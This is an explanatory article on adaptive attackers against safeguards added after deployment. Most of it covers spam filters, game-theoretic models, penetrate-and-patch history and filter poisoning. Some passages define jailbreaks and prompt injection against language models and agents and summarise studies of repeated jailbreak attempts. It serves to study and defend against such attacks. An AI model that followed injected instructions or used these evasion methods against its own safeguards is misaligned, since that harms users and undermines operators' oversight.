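# Adaptive adversaries against safeguards added after deployment

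## What are adaptive adversaries and added safeguards?

A spam filter trained on past mail learns to block messages that contain the word "Viagra". Spammers then write "vi@gra". People can still read the new spelling, but it wasn't in the filter's training data, so the advertisement gets through.

The spam filter is an added safeguard, which is a protective measure put on or around a system whose basic design is already fixed. Email lets anyone write to any address, and the filter doesn't change that. Fraud scores on a payment network, classifiers around a language model, warning prompts and approval steps are also added safeguards. The spammer is an adaptive adversary, meaning an attacker who changes method in response to the particular safeguard they face.

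A built-in limit, by contrast, is part of the system's design and makes the forbidden action impossible, so nobody needs to detect it. A mail system that accepted messages only from verified senders on the owner's list would block a stranger's advertisement however the stranger spelled it. It would also block every first message from a stranger, and receiving those messages is a good part of what email is for.

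### Basic terms

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, in this field usually "harmful" and "harmless". Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold, the value above which the input counts as harmful. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, give the arithmetic for naive Bayes, a simple method that early spam filters used. The score is the logarithm of the odds that a message is spam, and each word adds its own contribution:

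score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A false positive is a harmless input that the safeguard blocks, and a false negative is a harmful input that it lets through. If losing a legitimate message is ten times as bad as receiving a spam, and correct decisions do no harm, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed ten to one. Suppose that "Viagra" is 200 times as common in spam as in other mail, and that everything else about a message gives odds of two to one. If the word is spelled correctly, the odds are 400 to one and the filter blocks the message. If the filter doesn't recognize the spelling, the word adds no evidence, so the odds stay at two to one and the message goes through. The owner could lower the threshold to catch it, but would then lose legitimate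 mail that looks equally suspicious.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that succeed, and the two rates can differ widely. Someone who tries a hundred wordings to get one forbidden answer, and gets it once, has a success rate of 1 percent per attack and 100 percent per goal. A success rate therefore means very little without its unit and the number of attempts. The kind of test matters as much. A static test runs a safeguard against a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand. A spam filter can pass such a test by blocking all of last year's spam, but this doesn't show that it will block new spam.

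Attackers also differ in what they know. White-box access means full knowledge of a system's internals. Black-box access means only the ability to send inputs and see outputs, as a customer of an online service can. The outputs may be only labels or may include the classifier's confidence, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's classification of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Confidence scores are more useful to an attacker because they show whether a change to the input brought the attack closer to success, even if it failed.

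Three kinds of hostile input recur in the literature. An adversarial example is an input deliberately and slightly altered so that a classifier mislabels it; the classic case is a photograph with changes too faint for people to notice. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to produce output its developer has forbidden. Prompt injection is text from a third party, placed in material an AI system reads, that the system follows as if it were an instruction. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the example of an email assistant that receives a message containing an instruction to forward mail, which the mailbox's owner never asked it to do.

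The term "prompt injection" is not used consistently. Schneier also applies it to the case of a customer who talked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for $1. On the narrower definition, that case is closer to a jailbreak, since the instructions came from the customer rather than a third party. The distinction is worth keeping because the user works against the developer's rules in a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

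Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes a spokesman for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying "there is only ever 'next token'", where a token is a word or a piece of one. The weakness matters most for an AI agent, a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, email or a command line. An agent that follows a planted instruction may take a harmful action, such as sending money, rather than just producing bad text as a chatbot would.

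Displacement is the movement of attackers from a protected route to a less protected one, as when thieves who can no longer use stolen cards in shops use them on websites instead. The safeguard has then worked on the route it protects, but total losses may hardly have changed.

### Four moments at which protection can enter a system

Designers can protect a system before it is built by deciding which parts can access which data and which actions no user can take. For example, an email assistant designed without any way to send mail can't follow an order to forward anything.

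When a system learns from data, developers can also add safeguards during training. They train language models on harmful requests paired with refusals, which is usually called safety training. They can train a classifier on altered inputs in the hope that it will resist similar alterations later.

A wrapper is a layer added around the finished system at release, such as an input or output filter, a warning, or a request for the user's approval. A patch is a fix the operator makes after someone gets past the safeguards, such as writing a new rule, retraining the filter or closing the particular hole.

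Strictly, "added after deployment" describes only patches. Researchers usually study wrappers and patches together, which makes sense because in both cases the attacker faces a finished system with a layer around it and can probe that layer until something works. When the layer was added matters little to the attacker. Defenders, however, often write patches in a hurry and with one known attack in mind, which favours narrow fixes.

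Safety training is a borderline case. It takes place before release and changes the model's weights, so there is no separate layer for an outsider to switch off. But it comes after the developer has chosen the architecture and trained the model on a large amount of text. It adjusts the model's existing tendencies, which can make refusal more likely without making the forbidden output impossible.

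Safety training sits inside the model, but it belongs with filters among the added safeguards when the question is whether an adaptive adversary can get around it. The UK NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* supports this grouping. It lists detectors for injected text, training that teaches a model to rank instructions above data, and markings that show the model which text is data. It describes all three as attempts to "overlay" a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one.

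### Adaptation is different from ordinary change

Any classifier that stays in use for long will receive data unlike its training data, because new products appear, people pick up new slang, or a mail provider gains customers in another country. Machine learning specialists call this concept drift, and they usually correct for it by retraining the classifier on recent examples. Drift can be fast and expensive, but it is not an attempt to evade the classifier; slang, for example, changes for reasons unrelated to what a filter catches.

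An adaptive adversary changes its behavior in response to the safeguard. Dalvi and colleagues note that methods for concept drift let the process that generates the data change over time, but not as "a function of the classifier itself". In their notation, the adversary replaces each harmful input x with an altered input A(x), and the choice of A depends on the classifier C. If the defender replaces C, the adversary's best choice of A changes too. Retraining therefore removes the advantage of the current alteration and leaves the adversary to find a new one.

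A falling detection rate does not by itself show whether drift or adaptation is the cause. If two mail providers with similar customers run different filters, drift should degrade both in much the same way, while adaptation should produce spam tailored to the weaknesses of each. A new trick that appears soon after a new rule also suggests adaptation. Dalvi and colleagues sketch a history of spam that fits this pattern. Spammers broke up telltale words with punctuation and padded messages with innocent ones, operators modified the filters to detect this, and the spammers moved on to other tricks.

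The distinction also separates security from reliability. A measure that works against accidents may be worthless against a deliberate attacker, who will look for gaps in it. According to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the designers of commercial computers around 1970 assumed that any violation of the rules would be accidental. Their controls contained errors reasonably well but gave little protection against a user who wanted to break in.

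### What older security work had already established

The habit of assuming a well-informed opponent comes from military cryptography. In *La Cryptographie Militaire*, Kerckhoffs (1883) set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. He applied this to the tables, codebooks and apparatus, and explicitly not to the key. His reason was that too many people would have to carry the equipment, and the enemy might capture it in any engagement. He wanted the French army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

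The modern version of Kerckhoffs’ principle, as Petitcolas states it in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (2023), is that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and everything else counts as public knowledge. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system, and defended the assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic".

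Under this principle, an added filter should hold up even when the attacker knows how it works, which is an argument for white-box tests. The principle is harder to apply to a spam filter than to a cipher, because the filter has no close equivalent of a key that users can replace in a minute. An attacker would like to know the filter's learned weights, which the owner can replace only by retraining, probably on similar data and with similar results. Machine learning also lacks cryptography's proofs of security. NIST describes many machine learning defences as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they appear to work, and new attack techniques may defeat them. A white-box result describes what to expect once knowledge of the filter gets out, so it can overstate the danger from an ordinary attacker, who knows less and has less time.

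The first lengthy argument against adding safeguards late concerned shared military computers. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to be able to use the same computer at the same time, and a panel of specialists examined whether existing systems could be made safe for this. Anderson, who wrote up the panel's findings, concluded that unless designers include security from the start, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". The panel estimated what each approach would cost the Air Force and what breaking in would then cost a malicious user.

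| Approach | Cost to obtain, per system | Cost to penetrate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | $0 | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign and rebuild | $10 million | blocked |

On these figures, $500,000 of repairs raises the attacker's cost by $5,000. The figures are estimates by a panel that was recommending a development programme, and "blocked" describes a system that nobody had yet built. The case behind the second row is firmer. After a successful break-in exercise, one large system received more than 250 changes. Making and testing them took 10 to 15 person-years. A second team then broke into the system with less than one person-week of work.

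"Penetrate and patch" became the name for this cycle, in which a friendly team breaks in, the manufacturer closes the holes the team found, and everyone treats the system as secure. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, calls it a treadmill. He had taken part in several such exercises as an Air Force officer, and his best example is Multics, the operating system with the strongest security design his team had encountered. Multics checked whether a user's request was permitted and then carried it out, but the user could change the request between the check and the execution. Honeywell, the manufacturer, produced a new machine that corrected every flaw the team had reported, but the team broke in again through a flaw the corrections had introduced.

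Schell thought this was to be expected, because holes come from oversights in a hard design problem and the people who write the fixes face the same problem. New attackers also tend to find holes that earlier teams missed, and they can perfect an attack on a similar machine before they touch the target. An attacker needs only one hole that the designer missed. Anderson concludes that when a test team fails to break in, the security of the system is unknown.

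Schell was not an independent source, since he had managed the Anderson study for the Air Force and was arguing for a research programme that the Air Force had just cancelled. His examples also come from a setting where a single security hole could expose everything on the machine. The early conclusion about patching therefore applies most directly where one successful attack does serious harm. It applies much less directly to high-volume nuisances such as spam, where a filter that misses one message in fifty is still useful.

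*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) collects eight design principles to follow instead, which security engineers still cite. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the powers the job requires. An assistant that summarises email, for example, does not need the power to send it. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, and that designers should distrust shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. The Multics flaw was closely related, because the system checked the request correctly but the request changed before the machine executed it.

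Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse a request unless it finds a reason to permit it, because a mistake then blocks something legitimate and somebody soon complains. The principle is most directly relevant to filters, which normally permit whatever they do not recognise as bad. A filter's mistakes therefore let attacks through, and they may go unnoticed in normal use.

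Open design restates Kerckhoffs's principle. Economy of mechanism means keeping protection small enough to inspect line by line, which rules out relying on most large learned models for it. Separation of privilege requires two keys for a sensitive action, and least common mechanism minimizes the machinery that all users share. Psychological acceptability means that people can routinely use the protection correctly, and an approval step that interrupts someone forty times a day has to meet this requirement.

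Saltzer and Schroeder offered these as warnings rather than absolute rules, since nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. They also wrote that concentrating on protections that are logically impossible to defeat may lead to false confidence in the whole system, because an attacker can attack another part of it.

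## Why does the attacker who moves second have an advantage?

The owner of a spam filter sets its weights and threshold before anyone tries to get past it, so a spammer can write each message with that particular filter in mind. Dalvi and colleagues modelled this order of moves as a game with explicit payoffs, which makes it possible to measure the advantage of moving second.

### The spammer's calculation

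In the game, the filter's owner earns 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message that gets through, and loses 10 for each legitimate message blocked (100 or 1,000 in other versions). The spammer gains 20 from each message that gets through and nothing from a blocked one. The spammer also loses something by changing a message, because an advertisement full of irrelevant words sells less. In the simplest version, the spammer loses 1 for each added word.

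The filter is the naive Bayes classifier described earlier. Its score is a sum of log-odds, so words that are common in ordinary mail lower it. The owner's payoffs fix the threshold:

threshold = log [(1 + 10) / (1 + 1)] = log 5.5 ≈ 1.7

The top of the fraction is the difference between delivering a legitimate message and blocking it. The bottom is the difference between blocking a spam message and delivering it. So the filter blocks a message when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to one.

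The amount by which a blocked message exceeds the threshold is its gap. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap:

minimise Σ (cost of each change), subject to Σ (reduction in score from each change) ≥ gap

The spammer makes these changes only if their total cost is less than the gain of 20, and otherwise sends the message unchanged. When words have different costs, choosing the changes is a version of the knapsack problem, which can be very slow to solve exactly but is quick to solve if the scores are rounded. When every word costs the same, the spammer starts by adding the words that most strongly suggest a legitimate message.

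Suppose a message scores 3.2 above the threshold, and adding the four most innocent words available would change its score by −1.2, −1.0, −0.8 and −0.5. The first three lower the score by 3.0, leaving it 0.2 above the threshold. The fourth brings the reduction to 3.5, and the message gets through. The spammer loses 4 by adding the words and gains 20 by getting the message through.

The message still contains everything that made it look like spam. The trick works because the filter adds up the evidence, so signs that a message is legitimate offset signs that it is spam, and the spammer knows exactly how much to offset in this message. The filter's owner can't tailor the weights to each message, since one set has to serve for all mail.

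### What happened when the filter anticipated the attack

Dalvi and colleagues tested the model on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages were missed with a false-positive penalty of 10.

| What the spammer did | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipated the attack |
|---|---|---|
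| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Added words, at a fixed cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, at a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words to its messages, the ordinary filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. The second filter worked backwards from each incoming message, calculating which spam messages the spammer would have turned into it and adding up their probabilities. A message just below the old threshold with a few very innocent words then looked suspicious, because a lot of disguised spam would look like that.

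The second filter also blocked no legitimate mail in the two cases where the spammer added words, while the ordinary filter blocked two legitimate messages. A spammer who disguises everything seldom sends undisguised spam, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate. Substituting synonyms was a weaker attack because many words have few synonyms, but the second filter reversed less of that attack's effect.

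The recovery from 481 to 93 offers limited reassurance because the game stopped after the owner trained a filter, the spammer responded, and the owner responded in turn. Whichever side moved last did well. The spammer also planned the attack as if the owner were still using the ordinary filter, while the owner assumed that the spammer would always choose the lowest-cost disguise. Nobody had tampered with the training mail. Most importantly, each side knew the other's costs and payoffs, and the spammer knew every weight in the original filter. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that such complete knowledge was unlikely in practice, though they thought each side could make a rough guess.

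A defender can manage with less knowledge. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) gave the spam filter's owner only a range of possible values for the spammer's gains, costs and beliefs. The owner simulates many possible spammers and weights each disguise by how often they choose it. In a test on a public collection of 4,601 emails, with a spammer who could add one word, accuracy fell as the owner's uncertainty grew but stayed above 90 percent. When the spammer departed from the expected behaviour, this method did better than one that treated the owner's guesses as facts. The owner still had to know what kind of change to expect, because a filter that looks at n words faces up to 2ⁿ possible manipulations, too many to simulate without such a restriction.

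### Why the repeated game did not settle

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep responding to each other for more than ten rounds. The anticipating filter beat a plain one in every round, but the game never settled, and the owner's average payoff alternated between two values.

When a spammer adapts to a filter that is regularly retrained, each side's response is correct for the previous round. For example, a word such as "syntax" is rare in spam at first, so the filter counts it as innocent, and the spammer adds it to every message. At the next retraining, the word is common in spam and the filter stops counting it as innocent, so the spammer drops it. One retraining later, it appears only in legitimate mail and counts as innocent again, so the spammer goes back to using it.

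The same thing can happen in settings unrelated to spam. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose release changes the data their owners will use to retrain them. In a simple version of this setting, the model is a single number x, people respond by producing data equal to −L times x, and retraining sets x equal to the data. Suppose x starts at 1. If L is 0.5, x goes to −0.5, then 0.25, and so on towards zero. If L is 1, x alternates between 1 and −1 forever, although retraining would leave x unchanged if it started at zero.

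In general, whether repeated retraining converges on a stable model depends on ρ, the strength of people's response multiplied by a factor for the shape of the model's error function. Retraining converges when ρ is below 1. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. The proof concerns the worst case, so retraining may still converge for some filters, but an owner facing attackers who respond strongly can't count on it.

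### Finding the weak points by asking

Most spammers don't know a filter's weights, but they can open an account with the mail provider, send themselves messages and see which ones arrive. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) worked out how much an attacker can learn from such yes-or-no answers.

Their attacker starts with the spam message they would like to send, which the filter blocks, and a legitimate message, which it passes. Changing enough words in the spam turns it into the legitimate message, but then it no longer advertises anything. The attacker therefore undoes the changes one word at a time, sending a test message after each step and keeping the step if the message still passes. When no single change can be undone, the attacker tries to replace two changes with one new one, which also reduces the number of changed words by one.

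Lowd and Meek proved that when neither kind of step works any longer, the disguise needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The proof covers linear filters, such as naive Bayes, which add up a weight for each word, and it assumes that every change is equally burdensome to the spammer. Even determining whether a particular word can ever affect the outcome may be computationally intractable, but the spammer doesn't have to reconstruct the filter, only to find one message that passes with few changes.

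To test the search, they trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. One filter was naive Bayes and the other was a maximum entropy model, which learns its weights differently. They ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

| Words the attacker could use | Filter | Words changed (median) | Test messages (median) | Test messages (most) |
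|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common ones | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common ones | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random ones | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random ones | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

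In over half the runs, the disguise required at most 17 percent more changes to the message than the optimum, and the worst required 50 percent more. These figures leave out the runs in which the search never started, 16 percent for naive Bayes and 28 percent for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expected that a different pair of starting messages would usually solve that.

So an attacker who doesn't know the filter's weights can find almost as good a disguise as an attacker who does, but has to search for it by sending many test messages. At one test message a second, 9,000 messages take two and a half hours and 261,000 take three days. A provider that notices thousands of near-identical messages going to one account could make this much harder. But a linear filter gives a word the same weight in every message, so words that get one advertisement through will probably help with the next. Lowd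 and Meek designed the search to be easy to analyse, and "good word" attacks that use some knowledge of email need far fewer test messages.

They left open how much of this knowledge still applies after the owner retrains the filter. Their guarantee also covers only linear filters. According to *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025), most research on people who adapt to a classifier has the same limit, because only the linear case has a simple formula for the best response. The attacker's best move against a modern neural network is harder to calculate, but that doesn't show that a good enough move is hard to find.

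### Why the owner can't just be stricter

A lower threshold would block the message in the worked example, but the spammer can add more words. To make the disguise unprofitable, the owner has to raise its cost to 20. Suppose the spammer has plenty of further words that each lower the score by 0.5. Nineteen words then lower the score by 11.0, so the owner has to widen the gap from 3.2 to more than 11.0 by lowering the threshold by more than 7.8. Because the scores are logarithms of odds, the filter would go from blocking messages at odds of 5.5 to one in favour of spam to blocking them at about 440 to one against, which would stop this spammer but also block nearly everyone else's mail.

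The same trade-off appears in milder form in the Ling-Spam results. As Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate message from 10 to 100 to 1,000, the number of spam messages the ordinary filter missed rose from 94 to 124 to 165, even with no attacker. Lowd and Meek's filters were stricter. They blocked 10 percent of legitimate mail, partly because of inconsistent labels. Few users would accept that rate, and changing a few dozen words was still usually enough to get spam past the filters.

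False alarms constrain the defender more as attacks become rarer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) weights the penalty for false alarms in the defender's payoff by (1 − p) / p, where p is the share of users who are attackers. The weight is 1 if half the users are attackers and 999 if one in a thousand is. When attackers are that rare, the defender has to let most doubtful cases through, and an attacker can exploit this by looking doubtful instead of guilty.

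### What repetition adds

Blocked spam usually costs the sender almost nothing, so the sender can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a safeguard stops 99 percent of attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and in 300 attempts it is about 95 percent. If the defender improves the safeguard so that it stops 99.5 percent, the chance after 100 attempts falls to 39 percent, but it returns to 63 percent after 200, so halving the success rate per attempt only doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs. The defender gets more from limiting the number of attempts. Even with the 99 percent safeguard, a service that closes an account after 20 failures would hold the attacker to an 18 percent chance,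 provided that new accounts are hard to get.

Repetition can work even if the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, an early open-weight language model that picks its words partly at random. No request succeeded when the model answered each one once, but half succeeded when it answered the same requests 100 times each. A second language model judged success by how specific and convincing the answers were. Taking the best of 100 answers gives this judge 100 chances to make a mistake, so the true share may be lower.

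The formula assumes a constant p and independent attempts, and there are good reasons to doubt both. One reason is that p can vary between targets. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success against half of the targets and no chance against the other half. The average is still 1 percent per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each target the attacker has beaten only about 43 percent of them, and more attempts can never raise that above 50 percent. When targets differ, using the average p in the formula always overstates the average success rate after repeated attempts.

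Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on repeated attempts to jailbreak several language models with 159 harmful requests. The formula fitted each individual request. For most of the models, the average success rate over all requests rose much more slowly, because a few requests had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the slower rise follows a clean power law, the type of curve Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain, but it too treats success rates as varying between requests.

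An adaptive attacker's attempts aren't independent either, since the attacker revises each one based on the last. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), most of the successes came in the first steps and further revision added little, though one might expect later attempts to be better. The easy targets fell early, leaving the hard ones. The formula therefore works fairly well for blind repetition against one target, but it poorly predicts how many of a thousand different targets will fall.

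### When the defender moves second

But the owner can respond too. If a mail provider retrains its filter every night, the spammer has to commit first.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument precise by treating the side that updates faster as the one that moves second. Spammers fit their messages to a filter that stays in place for months. But if the owner retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers revise their messages once a week, the filter will have already adjusted to each new message for nearly all the time that message is in use. Spammers then do best to choose messages that will do well after the filter adjusts.

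Where one side's loss is the other's gain, moving second is never a disadvantage. Imagine that a filter can watch for only one of two tricks. A spammer who knows which one it watches for uses the other and always gets through. An owner who sees the trick first always blocks it. In symbols, with L for the owner's loss,

max over attacks of (min over filters of L) ≤ min over filters of (max over attacks of L)

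The owner moves second on the left side, and the attacker moves second on the right. The two sides are 0 and 1 in this example. The advantage therefore comes from speed, and attackers have it only where they are faster.

An attacker with an account can test a new idea in seconds, while the safeguard's owner needs correctly labelled examples of the new attack before retraining can help. Those examples usually come from attacks that have already succeeded, which gives the attacker the advantage. Spam is often an exception, because a campaign needs millions of messages and the early ones reveal it in time for the owner to respond.

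A second mover that reacts quickly can also be predictable, which lets the first mover exploit it. In an example cited by Zrnic and colleagues, the second mover was the pricing algorithm on ride-sharing platforms. Drivers logged off together, waited for the algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then came back to earn the higher fares.

The owner can also make the first move unpredictable. In the example with two tricks, an owner who secretly tosses a coin for each message will catch half the spam whatever the spammer does. Dritsoula and colleagues found that in most versions of their more general game, an attacker can design an attack to avoid any fixed classifier, so in equilibrium the defender has to choose at random among several thresholds. The defender should flag more profitable attacks more often, by just enough that the extra risk cancels the extra reward.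 If one attack earns 10, another earns 6 and detection costs the attacker 8, the defender should flag the first 50 percentage points more often than the second.

In equilibrium, the attacker mimics honest users. It uses the kinds of behaviour that the defender sometimes flags in the same proportions as honest users do. Whichever of these the defender flags, it loses as much from false alarms as it gains from detected attacks, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. Like Dalvi's game, this one assumes that both sides know the payoffs. It also assumes that attackers keep their reward after being detected, which fits a malicious app that made money before its removal. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit spam, because a blocked message earns nothing.

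A defence that relies on randomness is weak against an attacker who can keep trying. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly. If a classifier makes a fresh random choice each time and blocks this input nine times in ten, 22 attempts give the attacker a 90 percent chance of getting it through at least once. A classifier that made its random choice once and kept it would either pass the input on the first attempt or block it every time. In tests with images, the randomised version of one well-known defence became less accurate than the fixed version as the number of attempts rose.

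The two results differ because failure has different consequences for the attacker in each. In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, a detected attacker loses something, such as an account and its future earnings. Lucas and colleagues assume that a failed attempt uses few resources and carries no risk. Random checks can therefore deter an attacker who has something to lose, but they help one who can retry without limit.

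Even an owner who retrains and randomises a classifier can't keep its mistakes below a certain number over long periods. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies an owner who faces a long series of applicants, each of whom can alter an application in a limited number of ways. It proves that in the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × Δ, where d measures the complexity of the correct rule and Δ is the largest number of alterations open to any applicant. Randomisation can reduce mistakes in shorter series, but it can't bring them below this bound once the series is longer than about d × Δ². Hiding the random choice doesn't reliably solve the problem, since Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier result that it can leave the owner with errors that keep accumulating at a steady rate.

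The floor holds even though the model favors the defender by assuming that a perfect rule exists and that the defender knows every alteration an applicant could make. Ten times as many possible alterations make the floor ten times as high, so a defender can lower it by reducing the attacker's options but not by retraining faster.

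## How did spammers and spam filters adapt to each other?

A filter that blocks words on a fixed list misses "vi@gra" until someone adds it. Bayesian filters such as naive Bayes, which spread in the early 2000s, learn the new spelling once users have marked enough messages containing it as spam. The misspelling then becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because hardly anyone except spammers writes it.

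Spammers also tried adding words that filters counted as innocent. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that Paul Graham, the programmer who popularised Bayesian filters, argued in 2002 that this would fail. The most innocent words in anyone's mail are the names of friends and the vocabulary of a job, and a spammer can't guess those for millions of strangers. This argument is a good one when a filter is trained on one person's mail, but large providers also train filters on everyone's mail together, and the innocent words are then the same for every customer.

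### Good word attacks

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion to their 2005 work on searching for a disguise, Lowd and Meek measured how many innocent words a spammer needs to get past a shared filter. They used the same two kinds of filter, again trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and with false positives fixed at 10 percent. They scaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message lay exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through.

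| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | no number works | no number works | 0 |
| The most common English words | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 | 0 |
| Words far more common in ordinary text than in spam (best source) | 112 | 149 | 0 |
| The first good words that testing finds | 59 | 20 | 3,100–4,300 |
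| The best good words that testing finds | 29 | 9 | 62,000–69,000 |

Random words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already been padding their messages with them. The study's headline result, that 150 words are enough without any feedback, comes from the third row and assumes that the spammer picks the right source of ordinary text. News articles from 1987 were the best source against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where a spammer using them would have needed 735 words.

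A spammer who can see whether the filter blocks a message can test for good words instead of guessing them. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and changes it one word at a time into a spam message, sending each version to the filter until the filter blocks one. The blocked version differs by a single word from the last version that passed, so both are probably close to the filter's threshold. The spammer then adds one dictionary word at a time to the blocked version. If it now passes, the added word is a good word.

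Finding the strongest good words takes more tests. The spammer takes the barely blocked message, adds a word that suggests spam, and checks which good words outweigh it and still get the message through. Repeating this with other spammy words gradually separates the strong good words from the weak ones.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, so it would have looked better in a static test. But spammers could beat it much more easily by sending test messages. The filter gave a few words very large weights, which made it accurate on ordinary mail but also meant that the words spammers found had a stronger effect.

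### Retraining and its limits

Frequent retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. They disguised the spam in 5,000 messages with good words, retrained the filters on the result and tested them on another 5,000. Before retraining, the attacks made the naive Bayes filter block 63 to 87 percent less spam and the maximum entropy filter over 99 percent less. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much disguised spam as they had originally blocked undisguised spam.

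The test favored the defender because the spammer kept using the same list of 1,000 words after the filter had learned them, and because Lowd and Meek chose how heavily to weight the new examples based on what worked best on the test data. They also wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than the spammer's search for new words.

Graham-Cumming, who wrote the Bayesian filter POPFile, doubted that such attacks were worthwhile for spammers. He noticed that companies selling Bayesian products dismissed the attacks, while companies selling other products warned of them. In his own tests, only 0.04 percent of spam messages padded with random words got through. He did find a small set of words that worked, but finding them took 10,000 messages to a single user, each with a remote image that signaled if the user saw the message. A mail program that doesn't load remote images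 prevents this feedback.

That answer is convincing for a filter on one person's computer, but less so for a free mail service, where the spammer can be a customer too. However, Lowd and Meek simulated their attacker, so their results show what a patient spammer could have done, not how often anyone did it.

Retraining also gives the spammer a new opportunity, because some of the training data is the spammer's own mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this opportunity to attack SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter. Their attack messages contained 90,000 words common in online discussion groups. When the victim correctly labels these messages as spam, the filter learns at the next retraining that ordinary words suggest spam. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, or 1 percent, SpamBayes misclassified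 36 percent of legitimate mail. The attacker hopes the victim will then switch the filter off.

The attack was easier to notice than the figure of 1 percent suggests, because its emails were so long. When they made up 2 percent of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail together, and a check on message length would probably have caught them. In a second attack, which was harder to notice, the attacker tried to hide one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contained words likely to appear in it. An attacker who guessed 30 percent of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified it 60 percent of the time.

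Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards any message that makes the filter much less accurate. In a small trial, it discarded every dictionary-sized message and no ordinary spam. It couldn't recognise the targeted attack, because that attack harms only an email that hasn't arrived yet.

Graham-Cumming had concluded two years earlier that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable". His own attack needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered. Nelson and colleagues needed far fewer, but they were trying to make the filter useless, which is easier than getting a chosen advertisement past it.

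### Image spam

Spammers could also avoid the word statistics by putting the advertisement in a picture. Image spam appeared in 2004, usually with some innocent text for the filter to read, and by the end of 2006 it made up more than half of all spam. Filter developers added text recognition software, which extracts the words from a picture so that an ordinary filter can score them, and digital fingerprints of known spam images. Spammers then distorted the lettering and varied each copy slightly, which defeated both methods.

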